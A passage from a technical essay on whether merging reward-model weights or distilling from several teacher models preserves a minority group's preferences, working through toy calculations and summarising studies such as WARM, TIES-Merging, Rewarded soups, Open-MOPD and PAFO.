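| Who uses the feature | Output ensemble | Merged, two layers | Merged, three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in the same direction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the majority's models | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Only the minority's models | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
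| Everyone, but the minority with opposite sign | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The last row goes beyond the WARM derivation, in which features are either used or unused and never have opposite signs. If all the models extract the feature and differ only in whether the final layer rewards or penalises it, the averaged first layer still extracts it at full strength, and the final layer averages to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In this case, merging keeps everything the ensemble would have kept, and the remaining loss would occur with any single score.

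The scaling of a feature that only the minority's models use falls from 0.2 to 0.04 in the two-layer merge. Suppose that in a disputed pair, a feature only the majority cares about favours A and a feature only the minority cares about favours B. In the output ensemble, B wins if the minority's margin is more than four times the majority's. The minority's margin must be more than sixteen times as large in the two-layer merge, and more than sixty-four times in the three-layer merge. Merging the weights causes this loss, because averaging the same models' scores would have avoided it.

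Groups with compatible tastes are more exposed to this than groups with directly opposite tastes. In the film-review experiment of Chakraborty and colleagues, 80% of users cared only about a positive tone and 20% only about brevity. If a developer trained a reward model for each group and merged them, the toy analysis would give tone a strength of 0.64 and brevity 0.04. The merged model would still prefer the shorter of two equally positive reviews, but it would choose the longer one if its tone were slightly more positive.

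The squaring applies only to features that fine-tuning has to build in each model separately. A pre-trained network may already extract a feature, in which case every copy has it. The first layer then averages to 1, only the final layer differs between the groups, and the minority's feature gets a weight of 0.2. The pre-trained network probably already extracts whether an answer explains the Pell Grant. But a preference that depends on specialist knowledge, such as one for medical answers that follow local practice, may require the minority's model to learn a feature that the majority's model never learns.

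### Swapped labels are not quite a minority

Ramé and colleagues tested their explanation by swapping 25% of the training labels at random, so that the worse summary counted as the better one. They trained pairs of reward models on the corrupted data and compared merging their weights with ensembling their outputs. The merged models reproduced fewer of the swapped labels, by up to about six percentage points. They also did slightly worse on the correct training labels, about equally well on new examples of the same kind, and better on summaries from unfamiliar sources.

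Both methods still reproduced just under half of the swapped labels. The models ranked about 77% of new pairs correctly, so a model unaffected by the swaps would have matched only about 23% of the swapped labels by mistake. Merging therefore removed a modest part of what the networks had memorised.

Random label swaps differ from the votes of a real minority, so WARM's result with 25% of labels swapped does not show that merging erases minorities. A random swap can't be predicted from the text of a summary, so each training run memorises the swaps in its own way, and few of those quirks appear in every model. A real taste for brevity can be predicted from the text. Models trained on the same pooled data, as the WARM models were, would all learn roughly the same compromise about it. That puts p near 1, so merging would not change the compromise. Any harm to the minority would already have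 happened during pooled training.

Merging risks losing minority preferences when the models specialise. A taste found in all the minority's models and no others looks the same as an accident of a few training runs, because the formula contains only the share of models that use a feature, not why they use it. Ramé and colleagues suggest extending WARM by merging reward models from different clusters of labellers, with unequal weights to personalise the result, but they did not run this experiment. They also say averaging could benefit privacy by reducing "the memorization of private preference", but the same effect would hurt a group with unusual preferences.

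Merging also hides disagreement between the models, which an ensemble would reveal. If five separate models return margins of +2, +2, +2, +2 and −2, the developer can see that one ranks the two responses differently from the rest. The merged network returns a single margin of perhaps +1.2, which could also result from mild agreement among all five. Ramé and colleagues list this among WARM's disadvantages, since a developer can use disagreement within an ensemble as a warning that a score is unreliable.

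### What each merging rule does with a minority's update

Most later methods merge changes to the weights rather than the weights themselves. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) define a task vector in *CoMerge* as the fine-tuned weights minus the starting weights. The basic method, task arithmetic, adds the vectors together, scales the sum and applies it to the starting network:

θ_merged = θ_start + α × (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_N)

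Setting α = 1/N gives the plain average. If each group supplies one vector, the 20% minority and the 80% majority have equal influence, because the formula doesn't include group sizes. When the two groups use a feature with equal strength and opposite sign, their updates cancel and the feature doesn't affect the merged model's score. Weighting the majority's vector 0.8 and the minority's 0.2 gives the majority more influence again. The coefficients therefore determine how much influence each group has, although developers usually tune them for benchmark accuracy.

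Another widely used method, TIES-Merging, resolves conflicts between task vectors by choosing one sign for each weight. It first trims each vector to its largest changes. For each weight, it then adds up the positive and negative changes separately across models, picks the sign with the larger total, and averages only the changes with that sign. Suppose four majority models move a weight by +1 and one minority model moves it by −1. A plain average moves the weight by +0.6, so the minority model still reduces the change. TIES discards the minority model's change and moves the weight by the full +1.

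Sign election doesn't always favour the larger group, because it adds up the sizes of the changes rather than counting models. If the minority's model moves the weight by −5, the negative total wins by 5 to 4, and TIES applies −5 where a plain average would apply −0.2. Whichever side wins, TIES discards the other side's changes to that weight instead of averaging them in. This resembles majority collapse, but it happens separately for each of billions of weights, and a single preference is normally spread over many of them. A group could lose the election on some weights and win it on others, with unpredictable effects on which answer scores higher. Counting signs also can't show whether opposed preferences use the same neurons.

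With **adjustable weights**, developers don't have to choose one compromise for everyone. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) trained a separate policy for each of several reward models and kept them all. To serve a particular user, they averaged the policies with weights λ that suit that user. A minority's update then shrinks only for people who choose a low weight for it. A member of the minority can set that weight to 1 and get the minority's model unchanged. If the developer picks one λ and ships the resulting model to everyone, the method again produces a single compromise.

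The experiments mostly support the idea. With LLaMA-7b, a language model from Meta, merging two policies produced nearly the same range of trade-offs as training a separate policy for each weighting. Merging did slightly worse on news summaries and slightly better on Reddit posts. In an image-captioning test, setting λ to the user's weighting of the two goals worked almost as well as the best available value. But the goals were seldom opposed. For summaries, they were completeness and factual accuracy. For several other language tasks, the reward models all scored whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in how their developers had built them.

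One test did involve a sharp conflict. Rame and colleagues fine-tuned a model that locates objects in pictures, with separate versions for small, medium and large objects. Training on small objects made the model worse at large ones, and averaging the specialists' weights equally only matched the starting network's performance. Retraining one model on the average of the goals did no better, so the problem was the compromise between goals rather than the merging.

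These experiments also merged policies, not reward models. A policy can write a summary that is fairly complete and fairly accurate, and so earn a decent score from both groups, while a reward model can only compare the answers it is given. Rame and colleagues define connectivity by the average reward of the merged policy's outputs, and this can hold for two groups at once. If connectivity is defined by accuracy on disputed pairs, it can almost never hold for both.

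Policies have a weakness of their own, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) work out in *Merge and Guide*. They assume that each group's reward falls off with the squared distance from that group's ideal weights, but more steeply for some groups than for others. Reduce the network to one adjustable number, put the majority's ideal at 0 and the minority's at 1, and let the minority's reward fall ten times as steeply. An 80/20 merge lands at 0.2. The setting with the highest weighted reward is

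(0.2 × 10 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 × 0) / (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.71

Merging misses the best setting because a trained policy reflects where a group's reward peaks but not how quickly it drops from there. Like a Borda count, merging doesn't account for how much the minority has to lose. Xie and colleagues propose training each specialist on a blend of the rewards. They prove that, in this simple model, this brings the merged policy closer to the best setting for any weighting between about 15/85 and 85/15.

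**Pareto merging**, by Chen and Kwok (2024), reduces the cost of adjustable weights. Rewarded soups save nothing on storage, since the developer has to keep every specialist in order to mix them afresh. Chen and Kwok build one merged base that is the same for all users and add a small correction that depends on the user's weighting γ:

θ(γ) = θ_start + Σ λ_k τ_k + Σ γ_k M_k

The first sum is an ordinary merge. Each M_k is a compact matrix that moves the network towards specialist k, and together these matrices add about 0.5% to the size of one tested image model. The merge loses some of a minority's update, as usual, and the correction then restores part of it for users who ask. How much it can restore depends on how much of what made the minority's model different fits in so small a matrix. The matrix might hold a simple preference such as "explain the grant", but not a whole body of local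 knowledge.

Both methods require the user's weighting. When it is available, the network behaves like a conditional reward model. Otherwise, the developer has to fix λ or γ in advance, and the minority again gets whatever share the developer assigns.

### Conflicting preferences share every input

Much of merging's good reputation comes from combining skills, such as mathematics and programming. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Whoever Started the Interference Should End It* why models trained on different material can coexist in one set of weights. Each step of gradient descent changes a neuron's weights by a multiple of the neuron's current input. A layer's inputs change little during a short fine-tuning run, so the total update is approximately a weighted sum of the training inputs. The update therefore changes the neuron's output strongly for inputs similar to the training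 inputs and hardly at all for very different ones.

Suppose the majority's training pushes a single neuron's output to +1 on an input x, and the minority's training pushes it to −1 on an input y, with both inputs of length 1. The updates are x and −y, and an 80/20 merge gives 0.8x − 0.2y. If the inputs have nothing in common (their dot product is zero), the merged neuron outputs +0.8 on x and −0.2 on y. Both signs are preserved, and giving each update a merge weight of 1 would restore both outputs to full strength. If x and y are the same input, the merged neuron outputs 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, so the minority's sign is lost, and no choice of merge weights can restore it without losing the majority's.

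Preferences conflict when groups judge the same inputs differently. In the college-aid example, both groups' reward models receive the same prompt and answers, so the merged network cannot use the text to separate the two groups' weight updates.

But overlap alone does not cause interference. The WARM models shared all of their inputs and merged well because they had also learned from the same labels. In the one-neuron example, two updates that push towards +1 on the same input average to +1. Interference grows with overlap only where the models were trained towards different outputs. The one-neuron calculation shows this growth, but only for a single linear layer. The main theorem of Cheng and colleagues gives only an upper bound on interference, so it does not establish that interference grows with overlap.

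*DogeRM*, by Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), shows how easy merging can be when the models' preferences don't conflict. They merged a general reward model with a language model trained on mathematics, giving the mathematics model a weight of 0.35. Accuracy on mathematical comparisons rose from 68.2% to 85.2%, while accuracy on difficult chat comparisons fell from 47.6% to 44.7% and on safety from 44.6% to 43.8%. The mathematics model did not encode preferences between chat replies, so there was little to conflict with those in the reward model. The study also suggests that a merged model's margin can shrink for reasons unrelated to disagreement between people, which makes the margin's size an unreliable measure of that disagreement. As Lin and colleagues gave more weight to a programming model, the average margin on programming questions kept shrinking, even though accuracy had risen from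 78.9% to 84.3% at a weight of 0.35.

Measuring the angle between two task vectors hardly helps a developer predict which decisions a merge will overturn, even though vectors pointing in opposite directions should in theory interfere. In *Watch Where You Linearize*, Hidekel and Raviv (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between this angle and the accuracy lost across 30 pairings of image-classification tasks.

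Their alternative reached 0.75. They calculate how the outputs of the model being updated would begin to change if its weights moved in the direction of the other model's task vector, which takes one derivative and no merging. When they added a fifth of that vector, about 1% of classifications changed. The method predicted 82% of these changes, and 79% of the changes it predicted occurred. For a complete merge, its forecasts of the merged model's accuracy were off by 3.5 to 11.8 points, depending on the merging method. A second derivative, taken partway along the path, cut the error to between 1.1 and 3.2 points.

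For reward models, the same calculation would start from the majority's model and estimate how far the minority's task vector would shift the margin on each disputed pair. A developer could then list the decisions likely to switch from the majority's preference to the minority's before merging the models. Hidekel and Raviv tested mostly image classifiers with separate tasks, so the method's accuracy on opposed preferences is unknown.

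One of their findings also weakens the argument that merging must resemble an output ensemble. When they took the same derivative at the shared starting network instead of the fine-tuned one, the forecast for image models pointed in an almost unrelated direction. The network's response to another model's update had changed direction within the first few dozen training steps. In small trials with language models, the starting network was somewhat more informative. Fine-tuned models can thus be close enough to merge but too far apart for a straight-line approximation from their shared starting network. Specialists trained on opposite labels may well be further apart than the WARM models, which differed only in the details of their training.

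Methods for repairing interference usually assume that each input belongs to one specialist. *CoMerge* addresses a case that sounds like a conflict of preferences, in which merging a model trained to follow instructions with one trained for safety can destroy the safety behaviour. Zheng and colleagues run each specialist on its own task's prompts, treating its answers as good examples and those of a crudely merged model as bad ones. They then adjust 1,445 mixing coefficients to favour the good examples. The merged model averaged 99.7% of the specialists' performance. But when groups have opposed preferences, every prompt belongs to both specialists. If the majority's model supplies A as the good example for a prompt and the minority's supplies B, no set of coefficients can satisfy both. Hidekel and Raviv's correction method has the same limitation, since it fits the merged model to each specialist's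 predictions on that specialist's own kind of example.

### The nearest experiments

Helpfulness and harmlessness come closer to a true conflict, because both criteria apply to the same answer to the same prompt. Xie and colleagues trained a value model for each criterion. A value model is similar to a reward model, but it predicts from a partial answer what reward the finished answer will earn, so developers can use it to steer a language model word by word. The researchers merged the two value models at a range of weightings and compared the result with an output ensemble of the same models.

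The merged models and the ensembles offered nearly the same range of trade-offs. The ensemble was slightly better at balancing helpfulness against humour with one type of value model, while the merged model was better at balancing two qualities of summaries with another type. The merged models also responded to changes in the weighting at least as reliably as the ensembles. These results are the best available evidence that merging can replace averaging scores when the specialists have different goals.

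Xie and colleagues measured the average reward of finished answers, which doesn't settle what happens to a minority. They compared whole frontiers, the curves of achievable trade-offs between two goals. If merging turned a requested balance of 80/20 into 94/6, as squaring both shares would, the answers would move along the curve towards the majority's goal, but the curve would stay the same. Xie and colleagues do state the relevant hypothesis, that a merged model should rank responses in a similar order to the ensemble even if its scores are on a different scale. Comparing the two rankings pair by pair would test this directly.

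*Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* reports a less reassuring result from merging a language model trained to reason at length before answering with another trained to answer at once. The merged model was supposed to do either on request, but it behaved like whichever model had the larger weight, producing uniformly long or uniformly short answers whatever the prompt asked for. This is the closest result in the merging literature to majority collapse. It happened even though the prompt stated which behaviour the user wanted, information that a reward model with hidden context does not get.

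The remedy was to train each specialist on 70% examples from its own mode and 30% from the other. After merging, models trained this way kept both modes. The prompts still specified the mode, however, so each specialist could learn both behaviours and when to switch between them. Anonymous preferences don't indicate when to switch. If the majority's reward model learns from 70% majority and 30% minority labels, its margin on a disputed pair settles at ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and the minority's model settles at −0.85. If merging acts like averaging scores, an 80/20 merge gives a margin of 0.51, or a 62% chance of preferring the majority's answer. Training on mixed labels therefore makes the merged model less confident, but it still favours the majority's answer.

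Most work on merging reward models has not aimed to keep minority decisions. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) start with a fine-tuned language model and copy parts of it into eight "experts". One expert is always active and has a weight of 0.75. The other seven share the remaining 0.25, and the network activates only a few of them for each word. Fu and Xue train this network as a reward model on ordinary preference data, then merge the experts into one standard network. On small models, this method generally resisted exploitation better than WARM or output ensembles.

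Before merging, when two of the seven optional experts are active, each has an average weight of 0.125 on the words it handles. Merging starts by splitting the weight equally among all seven, which gives each about 0.036 on every word. Fu and Xue then adjust these weights on 1,000 comparisons from the training data, so an expert that is right about most people's preferences can gain influence, while one that serves a few people probably loses it. They caution that an expert's share of the weights is not the same as its share of influence over the output. The highest harmlessness accuracy in their tests, 59.8%, came from an unmerged version with two active experts, compared with 58.4% for the merged version trained with six. They suggest that choosing experts for each input can preserve useful specialisation, but all the experts learned from the same preference data, and Fu and Xue did not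 test groups with opposed preferences.

A limited search found no published experiment that merges the reward models of groups with opposite preferences and then scores each group on disputed pairs. A researcher could run one fairly simply by fine-tuning two reward models from the same starting network on the same prompts and answers, with labels from different groups, and comparing an 80/20 average of their weights with an 80/20 average of their outputs. The informative cases are the disputed pairs where the minority's margin is between four and sixteen times the majority's. Averaging the outputs gives the minority's preferred answer the higher score on all of these pairs. If the squaring in the WARM analysis holds for real networks, the merged model will score the majority's preferred answer higher on the pairs where the two groups care about different features.

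Some developers may weaken the minority's signal before merging any models. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes a way of training reward models for cultural minorities that gives less weight to judgments that diverge strongly from a global reward model, because a small divergence probably reflects a real cultural difference, while a large one is more likely to be an annotator's mistake. That may often be true of individual labels, but a minority's most strongly held preferences can also diverge the most. A reward model trained this way would have smaller margins on the pairs where the minority's preference needs a large margin to survive a merge.

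## Does a model distilled from disagreeing teachers keep their disagreement?

Distillation combines models by training a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of existing networks, the teachers, rather than by doing arithmetic on their weights. The teachers can differ in size and need not share a starting network. Because the student copies outputs, a minority's feature does not shrink from a fifth to a twenty-fifth as it can in a merge, and a large enough student can match the average of its teachers' scores almost exactly. But a student that outputs a single score has only one margin on a disputed pair, so it cannot match two teachers that disagree about it, and what it learns instead depends on the loss.

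### One disputed pair under each loss

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave distillation its usual form in 2015. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, illustrate it with a picture labelled "cat", to which a teacher gives probabilities of 72% for cat, 20% for fox, 6% for dog and 2% for rabbit. The label alone would not show that the animal looks more like a fox than a rabbit. The student learns from both:

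loss = −ln P_student(label) + λ × KL(teacher ‖ student)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and λ sets the teacher's weight. A reward model's comparison of a pair has only two possible outcomes, so the teacher provides just one probability per pair, or equivalently one margin.

This example leaves out the labels and uses the earlier pair of reward models as teachers. The majority's model has weight 0.8 and a margin of +2 for A over B, which gives an 88% chance of preferring A. The minority's has weight 0.2 and a margin of −2, which gives a 12% chance.

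*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) uses **squared error on margins** as its loss. The student's margin m minimises 0.8(m − 2)² + 0.2(m + 2)², which gives m = 1.2, the same weighted mean as an output ensemble.

**Cross-entropy on probabilities** averages the teachers' probabilities before converting them to a margin. The student's best probability for A is 0.8 × 0.881 + 0.2 × 0.119 = 0.728, which gives a margin of ln(0.728/0.272), or about 0.99.

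**Reverse KL divergence**, common in distilling language models, is KL(student ‖ teacher). Minimising its weighted sum over the two teachers averages their log-probabilities. A margin is a difference of log-probabilities, so the student's margin is again 1.2.

| What the student fits | Margin | Chance of preferring A |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers' margins, squared error | 1.2 | 77% |
| Teachers' probabilities, reverse KL | 1.2 | 77% |
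| Teachers' probabilities, cross-entropy | 0.99 | 73% |
| Teachers' decisions only, cross-entropy | 1.39 | 80% |

The student overrules the minority's teacher in every row, and the only trace of the disagreement is a margin smaller than 2.

If both teachers are calibrated, A gets 88% of the majority's votes and 12% of the minority's, so the 73% is its share of all votes. Cross-entropy distillation therefore has the same target as pooled training on the raw judgments. Training two specialists first doesn't change that target, but it may make it easier to learn. Fang and colleagues cite work by Menon and co-workers showing that a good teacher's probabilities are less noisy targets than individual labels.

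The two losses can lead to different decisions when the minority's teacher has a larger margin than the majority's. Under squared error, a large enough minority margin decides the outcome, as in an output ensemble. Under cross-entropy, no minority margin can change the decision once the majority's margin exceeds 0.51, because 0.8 times the majority teacher's probability for A is then more than a half. Squared error can therefore let a minority with intense preferences prevail, but a large margin isn't really a measure of intensity, because a Bradley–Terry reward model produces large margins for any group whose members vote consistently, including a group that is unanimous about something trivial.

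With many answers, another advantage of squared error is that the student can fit every averaged margin exactly, because the average of two scores is itself a score. Usually no single score fits the averaged probabilities, as the mixed 80/20 population showed earlier. A student trained on those probabilities with equal coverage of all pairs ranks answers by Borda count, just as pooled training does. Developers often soften the probabilities by dividing all scores by a temperature before converting them. At a temperature of 2, the cross-entropy margin in the example rises from 0.99 to 1.14, and at high temperatures it approaches 1.2.

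### Mixing the teachers first hides the conflict

A developer can compare the student with each teacher separately, as above, or with a single mixture of the teachers. Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Multi-Teacher Ensemble Distillation*, recommend the mixture. They show that the loss against it is never larger than the weighted sum of the losses against the separate teachers, and conclude that mixing is easier and avoids conflicting pressures on the student.

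For a weighted average of probabilities, however, the two losses differ by a constant that doesn't depend on the student, so the same student minimizes both. In the example, that student's loss against the mixture is zero, even though its preference on this pair goes against the minority's. Its loss against the separate teachers is the constant, 0.22, which measures how much the teachers disagree. Computing the loss against the separate teachers takes little more compute and lets the developer see that disagreement.

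How the teachers are combined matters more. Flouro and Chadwick set out five conditions for a sensible way to combine teachers. Both a weighted average and a geometric mean, which averages log-probabilities, meet them, though the proof of their bound covers only the weighted average. The geometric mean gives a very confident dissenter something close to a veto. If the majority's teacher gives a dangerous reply a 90% chance of being preferred and a safety teacher with weight 0.2 gives it a 0.01% chance, the weighted average is 72% and the geometric mean is 48%.

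One argument for using several teachers is that averaging them reduces noise. This assumes that each teacher's output is a common signal plus its own random error, in which case averaging K equally good teachers divides the variance of the error by K. But two groups with opposite tastes share no common signal on a pair they disagree about, so averaging the teachers trained on each group removes the preferences the developer trained them to learn.

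### Sending each example to one teacher

Developers who combine skills mostly route each example to the teacher for its subject rather than average the teachers. The current method is multi-teacher on-policy distillation. When the student writes an answer to a mathematics problem, for example, only the mathematics teacher rates it. The rating for each token (a word or part of a word) measures how much more probable the token is under the teacher than under the student. Training then raises the student's probability of producing the tokens with positive ratings.

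Routing differs from averaging only if the input shows which teacher will be used, as it does with mathematics and programming. The college-aid pair does not show this. If 80% of its appearances go to the majority's teacher and 20% to the minority's, the student's average loss is the weighted sum from the previous example, and its margin ends up at 0.99 or 1.2, depending on the loss. When the group is hidden, routing therefore has the same result as averaging, unless the student also receives some sign of whose view applies.

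Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MOPD*, tested whether conflict between teachers explains why routed students fall short. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, programming and instruction-following, then used reinforcement learning to turn three copies into separate specialists. They trained the student from the same fine-tuned model, using the true subject label to choose its teacher. The student improved on that model by only 35.6% as much as the three specialists had.

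Gao and colleagues measured conflict by having all three teachers score every token the student wrote and taking the gap between the highest and lowest log-probabilities. The gap averaged 0.126, meaning that the most favourable teacher gave the token a probability about 13% higher than the least favourable did. Only 0.62% of tokens had a gap above 1, which means the highest probability was more than 2.7 times the lowest. The share of such tokens was 3.9% for instruction-following and 0.31% for mathematics.

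They then tried to remove the conflict. Dropping the 1%, 5% or 20% of tokens with the widest gaps lowered the student's overall score by 0.52, 0.73 and 0.75 points. A "consensus" version, which averaged all three teachers on tokens with gaps of 1 or less and kept the routed teacher on the rest, lowered the score by 0.83. Because it left the wider gaps alone, this version doesn't show how averaging affects sharp conflicts, but its lower score suggests that even small differences between specialists carry part of their skill.

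The larger problem was answer length. Instruction-following supplied 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens, because its answers averaged 409 tokens against about 10,500 for the other subjects. Each token counted equally in the loss. Gao and colleagues gave each subject an equal share, shifted training towards subjects where the student was furthest from its teacher, and recomputed outdated ratings. Recovery rose to 83.4%, compared with 71.7% from merging the specialists' weights by task arithmetic, without distillation. If a policy were distilled from groups of people with every token weighted equally, users who like short answers could make up a fifth of the total but have only a hundredth of the influence. A student reward model avoids this problem because each pair of answers counts once, whatever its length.

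### When teachers do pull in different directions

A later study, *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found more conflict when it compared the directions in which different teachers would change the student's weights. The updates from the mathematics and programming teachers were mostly compatible. Adding a medicine teacher to either produced conflicting updates in a high proportion of the network's layers, and that proportion grew during training.

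A student with 4 billion parameters started at 41.0% on medical questions and reached 47.9% when it learned from the medical teacher alone. With ordinary routing, it ended below its starting score, at 39.5% when medicine was paired with mathematics and 40.8% when it was paired with programming. Tian and colleagues also ran the recipe of Gao and colleagues. It brought medicine back to about 47.3% alongside programming, but medicine fell to 38.8% with all three subjects together, so balancing the subjects' shares was not enough.

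The choice of teachers may explain much of this difference between the studies. Gao and colleagues' teachers were all copies of the student's starting model. Tian and colleagues' medical teacher was a separately developed model twice the student's size, so its writing style may have clashed with the other teachers' as much as its knowledge did. Neither study separates these causes.

The proposed remedy also uses the teachers that routing leaves out. For each token, it checks whether the subject's teacher and another teacher would move the student in the same direction. It gives the subject teacher's rating more weight if they would and less if they would not. It then removes part of the update that the other teacher opposes. Medical accuracy was 5.6 to 8.8 points higher than with ordinary routing, and performance in the other subject generally stayed level or improved.

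The medical, mathematical and programming questions in both studies have right answers, and one teacher is the appropriate authority on each question. Opposed values are a different problem because, on a disputed pair, each teacher is right about its own group.

Token averages are also a poor measure of a disagreement about values. Two teachers might write nearly identical advice on college funding but differ at a single word that begins a sentence about the Pell Grant. A gap of 30 at one token in a 400-token answer adds only 0.075 to the average, and Gao and colleagues recorded a maximum gap of 30.58. Their result shows that sharp disagreements were rare among their teachers, but it doesn't show that rare disagreements are harmless.

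Nor would correcting the updates help on a disputed pair. For a student reward model trained with cross-entropy, each teacher's update on a pair is

(teacher's probability − student's probability) × (the direction in weight space that raises the margin)

The second factor is the same for both teachers. When the student's probability lies between the teachers' probabilities, the first factor is positive for one teacher and negative for the other, so the two updates point in exactly opposite directions. Removing the part of one update that opposes the other then leaves nothing of it. Tian and colleagues prevent this by keeping a minimum share of each update. In their setting, the subject label still determines which teacher should prevail. But when two groups judge the same pair, keeping part of both updates returns the student to a compromise.

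### Trusting teachers that agree

Some methods go further and treat agreement as a sign of reliability. Fang and colleagues describe a family of methods that weight each teacher differently for each example, based on its confidence or how far it differs from the others. This makes sense if there is one correct answer and some teachers get it wrong. But if a teacher represents a minority's preferences, the same rule lowers its weight for representing them accurately.

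*CoMAD*, by Mandalika and V (2026), has an explicit formula. It combines three image models into a smaller one and weights teacher k in proportion to

exp((s_k + c_k) / 0.1)

where s_k is the similarity between the teacher's internal representation and the student's, and c_k is the teacher's average similarity to the other teachers. Apply it to four majority teachers and one minority teacher. Say the majority teachers have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.5 to the fifth, and the student is equally similar to all of them. Then c is 0.8 for each majority teacher and 0.5 for the minority's. Equal weighting would give the minority's teacher 20%, and the formula gives it 1.2%. As the student comes to resemble the majority teachers, s rises for them too, and the minority's share shrinks again. In image recognition the cost of this is probably small, and the smallest student gained 0.4 percentage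 points of accuracy over an earlier three-teacher method.

*Reliability-Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low-Resource Abstractive Summarization* (Sumit, Roy and colleagues, 2026) shifts weight from both teachers to a human-written reference summary when they conflict on a token. If this method were applied to the disputed pair, teachers with margins of +2 and −2 would keep 53% of the weight. At +5 and −5 they would keep only 10%, so the teachers would count for less when the groups disagree more firmly. The rest of the weight would go to the recorded human judgment. In anonymous preference data, that judgment comes from a member of the majority four times out of five, so the method would become more like pooled training.

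Using agreement alone also did badly at the intended task, summarizing in Bangla. That student scored 0.176 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary, compared with 0.210 for a student with fixed teacher weights and 0.216 for one fine-tuned without any teacher. Sumit and colleagues suggest that their student was already close to its teachers in quality, so distillation could add little. Like Gao and colleagues' result from masking disputed tokens, the low score also suggests that discarding disagreements can discard useful information, even when a right answer exists.

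### PAFO: specialists for the majority and the minority

*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to this question, which trains reward models for a majority and a minority and then combines them. Each model receives the prompt, the answer, a learned code for the user, and examples of answers the user liked before. The model trained on everyone's judgments serves as the majority's specialist. A copy of it is then trained further on a minority's judgments to become that minority's specialist.

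The student starts as a copy of a minority specialist. For each training pair, its teacher is the specialist for the group of the user who made the judgment. The student is trained with cross-entropy to match that specialist's probability, and also learns from the judgment itself. PAFO never averages the teachers' margins. The student is a conditional reward model because it receives the user's code and history. It doesn't receive the group label, but it can partly infer from these inputs which specialist is its teacher, so PAFO works where plain routing fails.

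All the users were simulated. In the Personal-LLM dataset, each of 100 users ranked answers by a personal weighting of ten existing reward models, and the minority was the 15% of users whose choices agreed least with everyone else's. Of the 500 users in DSP, 60% preferred an academic style, 25% preferred a business style, and 5% preferred each of three other styles. The table shows accuracy as a percentage.

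| Reward model | Personal-LLM minority | Personal-LLM majority | DSP minority | DSP majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| Personalised, trained on everyone | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| Minority specialist | 86.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 49.4 |
| Minority specialist after distillation from the majority's | 71.3 | 90.3 | 69.6 | 78.9 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

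The ordinary reward model's 31.5% on DSP is close to the 25% that majority collapse would produce. Each test pair set a user's favourite style against one of the other four, chosen at random. For minority users, a model that always chose the more popular style would be wrong in the half of pairs where the alternative was academic or business. In the other half, it would have to guess between two minority styles and would be right about half the time.

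PAFO improved on the ordinary model by 43.0 points for the DSP minority and 18.3 for the Personal-LLM minority, with no real loss for the majority. Most of the improvement came from personalisation, meaning telling the model who the user was, which accounted for 38.2 of the 43.0 points and 13.7 of the 18.3 before any distillation. Distillation added about 4.8 and 4.7 points respectively. On Personal-LLM, 4.7 points is 14 comparisons out of 300, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

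The student also lost most of the minority specialists' advantage over the personalised model, keeping 29% of it on Personal-LLM and 37% on DSP. Zhao and colleagues say they aimed to deliver as much of this advantage as possible without hurting the majority. The specialist alone would not have suited everyone, because its accuracy for the DSP majority was no better than guessing.

In the fourth row of the table, distillation erased almost all of the minority specialist's advantage. The student started with the specialist's weights but learned from the majority's model on every pair. Its minority accuracy fell from 86.7% to 71.3% on one dataset and from 82.7% to 69.6% on the other, roughly the personalised model's level. Giving minority judgments more weight in ordinary training did better, reaching 72.7% for the DSP minority, but majority accuracy was two points lower than the personalised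 model's.

In one example, a simulated user who liked literary writing asked for three things a job hunter needs. The personalised model scored a reply in verse 3.77 points below one in the voice of an experienced researcher. After PAFO, the verse scored 0.66 points above the researcher's reply.

Zhao and colleagues present the method as a search for Pareto improvements, changes that help at least one group and harm none. If a reward model can't tell users apart, any change that helps one group on a disputed pair harms the other, so no Pareto improvement is possible there. PAFO's gains on disputed pairs must therefore come from the user's code and history. The supporting theory also assumes that, on every pair, each specialist is at least as confident in its own group's choice as the student is, which training does not guarantee.

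### Following the nearest teacher

Fisch and colleagues use an alternative to averaging and routing: they distil a set of reward models by matching whichever one is closest to the student. Their student is a policy, and its margin between two answers comes from how far training has shifted the answers' relative probabilities. For each small batch of examples, the loss is the student's mismatch with the reward model it already fits best, plus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

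A student at 0 is equally far from teachers at +2 and −2. Once the student leans towards one, the loss pulls it most of the way there, and the other teacher stops mattering for that batch. The student therefore follows one teacher instead of settling on a compromise, and because the loss contains no group weights, that teacher can be the minority's. Which teacher it follows depends on where the student starts and on the other examples in the batch.

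Fisch and colleagues instead assume one true reward and treat the set as several guesses at it. They want a policy that improves on the starting one even under the least favourable guess, and they state that their constrained matching problem achieves this, but two opposed reward models are a counterexample. If the starting policy writes A and B equally often, any move towards A scores lower under the minority's reward model and any move towards B scores lower under the majority's, so the cautious choice is to keep the starting policy rather than match one of the reward models. The claim does hold if the set also contains every weighted mixture of its members. Fisch and colleagues also warn that too varied a set keeps the policy close to where it started.

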